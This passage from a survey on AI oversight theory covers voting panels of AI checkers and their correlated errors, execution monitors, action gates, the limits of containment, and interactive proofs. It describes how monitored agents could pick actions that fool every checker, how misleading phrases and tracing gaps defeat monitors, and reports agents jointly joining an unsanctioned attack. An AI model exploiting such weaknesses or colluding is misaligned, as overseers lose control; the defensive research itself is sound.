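For *f* corrupt parties, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree *f* instead of a line. The true curve passes through at least *n* − *f* of the points. A false curve can pass through at most 2*f*, with *f* from honest parties and *f* from corrupt ones. The true curve is certain to fit the most points only if *n* − *f* > 2*f*, which again means that fewer than one-third of the parties can be corrupt. Parties can add two secrets by adding their shares, and they can multiply them with a longer procedure. These two operations are enough to build any computation.

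*Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Rabin and Ben-Or, 1989) raised the threshold to just under half. Its protocol attaches random check values to the shares, so other parties almost always notice an altered one. Honest parties can then discard false shares instead of outvoting them. The protocol has a small chance of error and needs a broadcast channel on which every party receives the same message, but it still works however much computing power the dishonest parties have.

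Overseers could use such a protocol to draw the sample for a spot check. Each contributes a secret random number, and they reveal the total only after the agent has committed to its answers. As long as the number of corrupt overseers stays below the threshold, the agent can't learn the sample early.

**A single trusted gate.** Many oversight systems need less than Byzantine agreement. Suppose *n* reviewers, up to *f* of them corrupt, send their verdicts directly to one trusted program, which lets an action through once *q* reviewers approve. The corrupt reviewers can't get an action through by themselves if *q* is greater than *f*, and they can't block an action that all honest reviewers approve if *q* is at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1. A gate that requires unanimity is safe as long as at least one reviewer is honest and not fooled, but any one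 reviewer can block everything.

| Task | Corrupt parties tolerated | Limit on their computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one party's order, unsigned messages | Fewer than one third | None |
| Agreeing on one party's order, signed messages | Any number | They can't forge signatures |
| Joint computation, private channels | Fewer than one third | None |
| Joint computation, private channels and broadcast, small chance of error | Fewer than half | None |
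| Trusted gate, safe and able to make progress | Fewer than half | None |
| Trusted gate requiring unanimity, safe only | All but one | None |

All these results show what a given number *f* of corrupt parties can achieve, but not how many parties an adversary can corrupt or fool.

### AI models as Byzantine nodes

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building AI systems from 3*f* + 1 modules that receive the same input and act only on an output that enough of them accept. Four modules tolerate one arbitrary failure, at about four times the computing cost. The aim is that no single faulty or deceptive model can push through a dangerous action.

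One of their examples is a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth as a person, so the car drives on. That is right if the fifth module is malfunctioning, but fatal if it is the only one classifying the object correctly. Overseers would often do better to let a single objection block the action, although this also blocks more harmless actions. If seven independent reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of harmless actions, together they block about 30% of them.

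The more basic problem is that *f* can equal *n*. If all the modules are copies of one model, an input that exploits a flaw in the model can make every copy fail, and no threshold in the table covers that case. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a flaw affecting more than *f* modules voids the guarantee, and they recommend modules with different designs, training data and suppliers. They cite the Space Shuttle, which had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running independently written software as a backup. They also warn that modules trained towards the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision.

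The agent's capability therefore matters, because a more capable agent may find inputs that fool more of the checkers, even though a fixed number of corrupt checkers gain nothing from being more capable. Whether giving the checkers different designs prevents this is an empirical question, which software engineers first asked about programs written by people.

### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. The argument for this method assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. Each program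 had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

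Knight and Leveson describe two of the shared faults in detail and blame them on gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than on the specification. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

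The result was contentious, and Knight and Leveson later complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed their work. They had studied one application and concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it never helps.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding agents with 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs had the same bug, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.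 Changing the language or the agent often didn't change which inputs a program failed on.

Voting still improved ordinary reliability. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419.

The gain is much smaller than it would be if failures were independent, though. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain they calculated for independent failures. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or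 the wording of the prompt.

### Language models as judges

An AI overseer usually has to judge something rather than write a program. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

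The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where we would expect less than one if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

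*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With *k* = 9 and *ρ* = 0.39, that is about 2.2. However many judges of this kind are added, the total can't exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, which might seem to explain the result, but a different test with fixed correct answers gave a similar figure of 2.0.

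More accurate models may make less independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. This is a problem for oversight because designers would naturally pick the most accurate models as checkers.

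A majority of models can be wrong when a minority is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so all fifteen agreed on a wrong answer at most 1.6% of the time. Requiring unanimous agreement would therefore have let through few errors, though it would also have blocked many correct answers.

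### Seven checkers, independent and correlated

Suppose seven checkers examine an agent's actions, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. Byzantine agreement among 3*f* + 1 checkers tolerates *f* fooled ones, so seven checkers can tolerate two. A majority vote approves a harmful action if at least four checkers miss it.

If the checkers fail independently, the chance that at least four of them miss a given harmful action is

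35(0.1)⁴(0.9)³ + 21(0.1)⁵(0.9)² + 7(0.1)⁶(0.9) + (0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

or 0.27%.

For the correlated case, take Kohli's panel with one model from each of the seven families. It was worth 1.93 independent judges, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44. A simple way to model this is to assume that on a random 44% of harmful actions all seven checkers give the same verdict, as if one had decided for all, and that on the rest they judge independently. Each checker still misses 10%. The majority now misses

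0.44 × 10% + 0.56 × 0.27% ≈ 4.6%,

about 17 times as many.

| Harmful actions that fool | Independent | Correlation 0.44 | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 checkers (Byzantine guarantee void) | 2.6% | 5.8% | 10% |
| At least 4 checkers (majority approves) | 0.27% | 4.6% | 10% |
| All 7 checkers (unanimous approval) | 0.00001% | 4.4% | 10% |

Requiring unanimity makes a miss almost impossible if the checkers are independent, but it barely helps with the correlated checkers, and adding more of the same kind could never bring the miss rate below 4.4%. The exact numbers depend on how the correlation is modeled, because the same average correlation can come from errors shared by all the checkers or by only a cluster of them. Hossain and colleagues found that these two patterns call for different voting rules.

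The same arithmetic applies when the layers of protection are different safety techniques rather than copies of a checker. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses.

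All these percentages describe inputs that nobody chose to fool the checkers. A monitored agent chooses its own actions, so if it can recognise the 4.4% of harmful actions that fool every checker, it can get one through every time. A worst-case guarantee would require that no available action fools more than *f* checkers, and measuring correlations on a test set can't establish that.

Agents can also exceed the threshold by acting together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents, far more than one third, had joined an unsanctioned attack.

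### Counting groups instead of parties

The obvious remedy is to use models that differ more. Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier models were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, but that adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8, because the large and small models made largely different errors. The mixed panel was slightly more accurate than the six frontier models (91.5% against 90.0%), but less accurate than the three strongest alone (93.3%). Designers may therefore have to give up some accuracy to gain independence.

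Using models from different companies isn't enough to make a panel independent. In Kohli's experiment, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, and choosing the best model from each family gave a slightly less independent panel than using all nine models. People seem to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between four and six independent ones on the same tasks, so adding human reviewers might help more than adding another model.

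The theory can also account for shared failures. In *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Hirt and Maurer (1997) replaced the number *f* with a list of sets of parties that may be corrupt at the same time. Secure computation without any chance of error is possible against an unbounded adversary exactly when no three sets on the list together include every party. Byzantine agreement with unsigned messages has the same condition. If the list contains every set of *f* parties, the condition reduces to *n* > 3*f*.

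Suppose four of the seven checkers are copies of model W, and the other three are models X, Y and Z. A protocol that counts individual failures tolerates at most two among seven checkers, so a flaw in W that makes all four copies fail breaks the guarantee. A protocol can instead be designed around a list of the sets of checkers that might fail together, which here are the four W copies, X alone, Y alone and Z alone. No three of these sets include all seven checkers, so the protocol can tolerate the failure of any one set, even the four W copies. But if a single flaw could affect both X and Y, those two form one set. That set, the W copies and Z together include all seven checkers, so no protocol can provide the guarantee.

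A trusted gate is less demanding because it can require approval from every group, and then it fails only if one action fools them all. In either case, the designer has to know which checkers can fail together, and the evidence from language models suggests that grouping them by company would get this wrong. Treating a checker as a separate group is easier to justify if it works differently from the others. For example, a checker could be a fixed rule that forbids certain actions whatever reasons the agent gives.

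## What can a monitor enforce on a program it does not understand?

An execution monitor checks a running program one step at a time and halts it before any step that would break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. The monitor doesn't analyze the program's code or predict its later steps, so it can supervise a program far more capable than itself. But it can enforce only certain kinds of rule, which theorists have identified fairly precisely.

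### Why only safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a mechanism that only watches a program's steps and halts it can enforce nothing but safety properties. Call one complete execution of a program a run. A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run separately, because the monitor sees only the run in front of it.
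2. If the beginning of a run is unacceptable, so is every continuation. The monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the program might stop at any moment.
3. Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after finitely many steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to halt it.

If any run violates such a policy, then by the third condition some finite beginning of the run is already unacceptable, and by the second condition nothing that follows can make it acceptable. This is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

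A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) showed that Schneider's class is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce, because a real monitor also has to compute its verdicts. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gave an exact boundary for monitors that can only halt programs and must leave acceptable runs unchanged. Such a monitor can enforce a safety property if and only if the property permits a program to do nothing and an algorithm can tell whether any given finite run is acceptable.

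Schneider describes monitors as automata, simple machines that change state as they read each step. One example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where it allows everything. A file read moves it to the state "file read", where it allows everything except sending. Here are two runs with the same three steps in a different order:

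| Step | First run | State afterwards | Second run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | No file read | Read file | File read |
| 2 | Read file | File read | Calculate | File read |
| 3 | Calculate | File read | Send | Program halted |

The monitor allows the whole first run and halts the second before the message is sent. It would halt the second run even if the message were only "good morning", since the automaton does not check what messages contain.

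### What the guarantee assumes

This guarantee holds however intelligent the program is. What the automaton blocks depends only on the sequence of steps, not on how the program chose them, and it blocks a send after a file read in every possible sequence.

The guarantee depends entirely on assumptions about access. The monitor must be able to stop the program, every relevant step must pass through the monitor, and the program must be unable to alter the monitor's rules or memory. Schneider adds that the definition of "send" must cover every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. If the designers miss one, the theorem does not apply to their system.

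Monitors also combine more easily than the panels of AI judges in the previous section, because we don't have to assume that the monitors' failures are independent. If several monitors watch the same program, they enforce all their rules, since any one of them can halt it.

### Leaks and endless waits

Some important policies fail Schneider's conditions. One is that a program's messages must not depend on a secret. A monitor can't check this from a single run, because the answer depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.

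*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges a team meeting. The assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and the assistant offers Wednesday if Tuesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting but Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is harmless on its own, but the choice between them depends on the type of appointment, so it leaks why the user is busy on Tuesday.

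Pandey and colleagues' policy requires any two runs with the same public inputs and the same authorised information to make the same disclosures. They prove that a monitor that sees only single runs and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation. Every run complies when taken alone because it matches itself, so any alarm about a single run would be false.

A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. The rule "no send after a file read" keeps the contents of files from leaking through messages, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the files. A similar rule would forbid the assistant to propose any times once it had seen the reasons for the user's appointments.

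An overseer that compares runs can catch leaks it would miss by checking actions one at a time. Pandey and colleagues showed nine language models the individual actions from a leaking pair of runs, and the models approved nearly all of them. When the models saw both runs together, they flagged the leak. An overseer that can rewind the agent, as in Guan and colleagues' protocol, could deliberately produce pairs of runs to compare. If the agent's behaviour is partly random, though, a difference between two runs may be due to chance, and comparing more runs gives only statistical evidence.

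A monitor also can't enforce availability. "No user waits forever" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce a deadline in seconds, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. It can enforce a deadline measured in the program's own steps, because halting the program stops the count. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can prevent a seller who has received payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

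### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues studied edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert actions on its behalf. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of runs that already obey the policy.

Suppose a policy requires any program that acts to eventually write an audit record. A monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce this, because a program whose first action is something else violates the policy until it writes the record. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back each action while responding to the program as if the action had happened. When the program writes the audit record, the automaton releases everything in the original order. If the program never writes the record, none of its actions take effect.

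This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the monitor always has another chance to release the actions it has held back. Every safety property qualifies, and so does any policy that requires complete transactions. The rule that every opened file must eventually be closed does not qualify, because a program could always open the next file before closing the previous one. Every file would eventually be closed, but they would never all be closed at the same time.

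Holding actions back also works only if the program can continue without their real effects. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Many of the things people want AI agents to do depend on real effects in this way.

### Irreversible actions and fallible judges

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents that send email, move money and call outside services. The monitor is a gate that must decide on each action before it happens, and nobody can undo an action once it is taken. Ray first assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any factual questions in its rules. The gate can then enforce a policy without interfering with compliant runs if and only if two conditions hold: the policy is a safety property that permits at least one run, and an algorithm can use those answers to tell whether the actions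 so far are acceptable.

Such a gate is strictly weaker than an edit automaton. To enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", an edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide as soon as the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. A gate can still enforce many practical rules, such as a daily limit on transfers to each recipient or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

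Designers may also want to check a set of rules before using it, for example to find out whether it would ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so an algorithm that answered the question would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. The gate would still work, since it only has to apply the rules to one action at a time. Ray also describes a more limited language for which an algorithm can always answer the question. In this language, counters only go up and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers, which is enough to express spending limits and withdrawn permissions.

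The guarantee weakens if a rule contains a term that only a fallible classifier can judge, such as "personal data" in "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient". The gate will then miss some violations and block some harmless messages. For any miss rate that the designer tolerates, the information available to the classifier sets a minimum rate of false blocks, and combining or adjusting classifiers that use the same information cannot reduce the rate below that minimum. The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of attempted violations. If a classifier misses each violation independently with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

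Ray tested 23 AI judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them malicious. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, the calibration procedure set every judge to block everything. The small sample is probably much of the reason, since Ray calibrated the judges on only half of the instructions at a time. With a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

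Calibration also assumes that future violations will resemble the ones in the sample, and an adversary can make sure they don't. Adding a short misleading phrase to the judges' input raised the miss rate of eight of eleven judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

In a test with a working agent, the stricter of two gates reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of 949 episodes. It blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a few paired runs, an attack succeeded only when the gate was on, because blocking one action changed what the agent tried next.

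### Rules with a machine-checked proof

Engineers can avoid relying on fallible judges by limiting the rules to what software can observe directly. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) presents a monitor of the same name that does this for agents that type commands into a computer. The monitor runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It then translates the record into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload". The command's effects become real only if the rules permit every action.

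Tether also labels files by how sensitive they are, and the labels follow the data. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then uploads the report again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now carries the inventory's label. Tether can't track data inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, it treats the second as containing data from the first. Here too, Tether enforces a stricter rule in place of a ban on leaks.

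Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. For a policy with 24 rules, they proved seven guarantees that hold for any sequence of permitted actions, however long. One is that an agent starting without secret data never gets any into its working memory. Such a proof shows that no permitted action can lead from a good state to a bad one. They used a language model to look for the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

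The proofs cover the simplified actions, so they hold for the real computer only if Tether translates the agent's commands correctly and the operating system and recording software work as intended. When Sistla and colleagues had another AI agent attack the system, 40% of its attempts succeeded against an early version, and the gaps were in the tracing software. After the researchers fixed these gaps over three versions, no attempts succeeded.

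On two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. An AI monitor, Claude Code's Auto Mode, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with its default settings and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison probably favours Tether, because its designers refined the policy by trying drafts on benchmark runs. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other are outside the scope of any formal monitor, because somebody has to judge the content. For example, an agent can put malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit without breaking any rule about files.

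### Predicting what a program will do

An overseer could instead read a program's code and predict whether it will cause harm. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, limits this approach. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligent AI. They assume that such a machine could run any program, and they define containment as letting it act if and only if it will do no harm. This would require an algorithm that can always tell whether a program will harm humans. If one existed, we could take any program T and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then performs a harmful act. The new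 program would cause harm if and only if T eventually stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

An execution monitor can handle the program in this proof without predicting whether T will stop. It lets T run for as long as T takes, and halts the program if it reaches the harmful act. This works only if the harmful act is a step that the monitor can recognise, such as deleting a protected file, and harm to humans is usually harder to recognise than that.

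The definition of containment also requires more than safety. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can both block every dangerous program and block only dangerous ones. An overseer can still block every dangerous program by refusing any program that nobody has shown to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that some errors are unavoidable even in the best case, but all of those errors can be refusals of harmless programs.

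It is often possible to show that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions because they think a machine needs full generality to help with problems like epidemics and poverty. Melo, Máximo and colleagues support the restrictions in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), and propose building AI systems from operations that designers have already proved to be aligned.

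A monitor that allows only programs with a proof of safety will refuse some safe ones, because some safe programs have no such proof, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so to certify it, an overseer would have to prove the conjecture. An overseer can in principle determine whether a program acts safely within a time limit, but for some programs the check takes about as long as the limit itself.

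Refusing programs that the monitor cannot check may be only a modest drawback in practice. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from specially constructed programs rather than typical ones. The agent can also often rewrite a refused program so that it is easier to check. For instance, the Goldbach program would be plainly safe if it reported its result and left out the forbidden action.

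The overseer doesn't have to find the proofs itself. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the policy, and a simple checker verifies the proof before the program runs. A capable agent could write such proofs for its own programs. If the checker accepts only valid proofs, the guarantee holds regardless of the agent's capability or goals.

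## Can a weak verifier check the work of an unboundedly strong prover?

Proof-carrying code works only if the agent can write a proof short enough for the checker to read, and many true claims probably have no such proof. For example, a written proof that White can always win from some position in a board game may have to cover every possible reply by Black. In an interactive proof, the weak party (the verifier) asks the strong party (the prover) random questions instead of reading a complete proof. This works well for precisely defined computations, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Checking is harder when the computation relies on human judgments, and the protocols for that case need extra assumptions about the computation or more control over the prover.

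*Sumcheck*, a set of MIT lecture notes, recounts that proofs from Euclid onwards were lists of formulas derived from axioms, until Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff changed the definition in the mid-1980s. Their verifier tosses coins and must run in polynomial time, while the prover has unlimited computing power. The proof must have completeness, meaning that an honest prover with a true claim usually succeeds, and soundness, meaning that no prover is likely to get a false claim accepted.

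The verifier's coin flips are essential because a prover that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the verifier would then just be reading an ordinary proof.

### Catching a lie about a sum

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum with too many terms to add up. Suppose a machine has three switches, *x*, *y* and *z*, each off (0) or on (1). A setting is safe if at least one of *x* and *y* is on, and *z* is on whenever *x* is. Four of the eight settings are safe, but the prover claims five are.

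The verifier first turns the rule into a polynomial:

*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *x* + *xz*)

This equals 1 for every safe setting and 0 for every unsafe one, so the number of safe settings is the sum of *g* over all eight settings. Both parties do their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The polynomial also has values at points such as (10, 7, 4), which don't match any setting of the switches, and the protocol relies on these extra points.

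In the first round, the prover has to sum *g* over the four settings of *y* and *z* and send the result, a polynomial in *x* alone. The correct polynomial is 2 + *x* − *x*². It equals 2 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which adds up to four, so sending it would expose the false claim. The liar instead sends a polynomial whose two values add up to five, such as 2 + 2*x* − *x*², which equals 2 at *x* = 0 and 3 at *x* = 1. The verifier then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and substitutes it for *x*. The liar's polynomial gives 23, while the correct one gives 13. The liar now has to defend a new false claim, that *g* with *x* fixed at 10 sums to 23 over the settings of *y* and *z*.

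The next two rounds do the same for *y* and *z*:

| Round | Correct polynomial | Liar's polynomial | Liar's values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Correct value there | Liar's value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + *x* − *x*² | 2 + 2*x* − *x*² | 2 + 3 = 5 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 2 | 21 + 72*y* | 21 + 82*y* | 21 + 2 = 23 | 7 | 20 | 90 |
| 3 | 73 + 76*z* | 73 + 45*z* | 73 + 17 = 90 | 4 | 74 | 51 |

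In each round, the liar's two values add up to what the previous round requires, so the verifier has no reason to object yet. But the last claim is that *g*(10, 7, 4) = 51, which the verifier can check alone by putting the numbers into the formula. The answer is 74, so the verifier rejects.

The liar escapes only if a random number happens to land where its polynomial agrees with the correct one. From then on, the claim it has to defend is true. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one. Here *g* has degree 2 in *x* and degree 1 in *y* and in *z*, and the verifier rejects any polynomial of higher degree. The chance of escape is therefore at most

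2/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 4/101,

or about 4%. (The liar in the table does slightly worse. It escapes only if the verifier draws a 0 in some round, which happens about 2.9% of the time.) Three independent runs reduce the bound to about 0.006%, and so would a much larger prime than 101 in a single run. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the prover has to send each polynomial before it sees the next random number.

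With three switches the protocol saves no work, since the verifier could try all eight settings. But 50 switches have about 10^15 settings, and the protocol takes only 50 short rounds. As a16z crypto's *The Sumcheck Protocol* explains, the verifier evaluates the polynomial at one random point instead of adding up all the values.

Shamir extended this idea in 1992 by proving that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with an interactive proof, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE includes questions of the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that …", so a prover could convince a weak verifier that White wins without the verifier having to search the tree of moves. The proof turns the question into arithmetic, much as the verifier did with the switches,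 with extra steps to keep the degrees of the polynomials low.

The honest prover in Shamir's theorem may need an impractical amount of time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later designed "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than running the computation would take. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

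### When the computation consults a person

Now suppose that *x*, *y* and *z* number the eight clauses of a contract, and that *g* equals 1 if a lawyer would approve the clause. The prover claims that five clauses pass. At the end of the protocol, the verifier again needs *g*(10, 7, 4), but no clause has that number, so there is nothing for the lawyer to judge.

The verifier could take the simplest polynomial that fits the lawyer's eight real answers and use its value at (10, 7, 4). That value is a weighted sum of all eight answers. If the lawyer approves clause (1, 1, 1), the approval adds 10 × 7 × 4 = 280 to the sum, which is 78 modulo 101. Approving clause (0, 0, 0) adds (1 − 10)(1 − 7)(1 − 4) = −162, which is 40 modulo 101. None of the eight weights is zero, so the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about every clause, which the protocol was meant to avoid. The prover could supply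 the value, but the verifier could not check it.

Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, which answers questions but can't be inspected. A proof system relativises if its guarantee still holds whichever oracle the computation consults. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, but Guan and colleagues note that it still holds if the oracle also answers questions at the extra points, which a person can't do.

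The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has proposed a rule of thumb that an interactive proof result is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both quote this rule. The reasoning is that overseers will often have to rely on human judgment, which they can consult but can't write down as a formula. The rule matters less for tasks that have a precise specification. Debate between two AI models relativises, but it needs one of them to argue for the truth.

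No single-prover protocol can relativise for every computation and still save the verifier much work. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for computations that consult a random oracle, whose answers are fixed but random, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. The result holds even if the verifier and prover interact, and even if the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

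The intuition, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is that the verifier has to check every oracle answer if the output depends on all of them being right. Suppose the question is whether a million lines of code are free of backdoors, and only an expert can recognise a backdoor. The prover reports that there are none, but there is one. A verifier that shows the expert 1,000 random lines will find it 0.1% of the time. A prover can show that there is a backdoor by pointing to the line, but it has no comparable way to show that there isn't one.

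### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting which computations they cover. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If 700 of 1,000 reviewers approve a document and a simple majority decides, changing up to 199 answers does not change the verdict, so the vote is 0.199-robust. If only 501 approve, one change can reverse the verdict.

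Robustness lets the verifier detect a wrong output with spot checks. Suppose the prover lists every question and answer in the computation. If its claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false, so a random check finds a false answer with probability above ε. A few multiples of 1/ε checks are enough to find one with high probability.

The verifier also has to make sure that the prover lists the right questions and draws the right conclusion from the answers. If the computation fixes all its questions in advance, the protocol works as follows:

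1. The prover works through the computation and records every question and answer.
2. The two parties run a proof that the record leads to the claimed output. This kind of proof lets the verifier look at only a few entries, in return for a weaker guarantee: the verifier is sure to notice (with high probability) only if the true record is far from any that would lead to that output. Robustness ensures that a false claim is always this far off.
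3. The prover reveals the entries that the verifier wants to see, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself.
4. The two parties run an ordinary interactive proof that the computation really asks those questions.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest prover could choose among many slightly different records after learning which entries the verifier requests. Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover send a checksum of each stage at the start. At most one record close to the true one can match the checksum, so the prover can't switch between records later.

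They prove four results. In the table, *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, and *d* is the number of stages of questions. The entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

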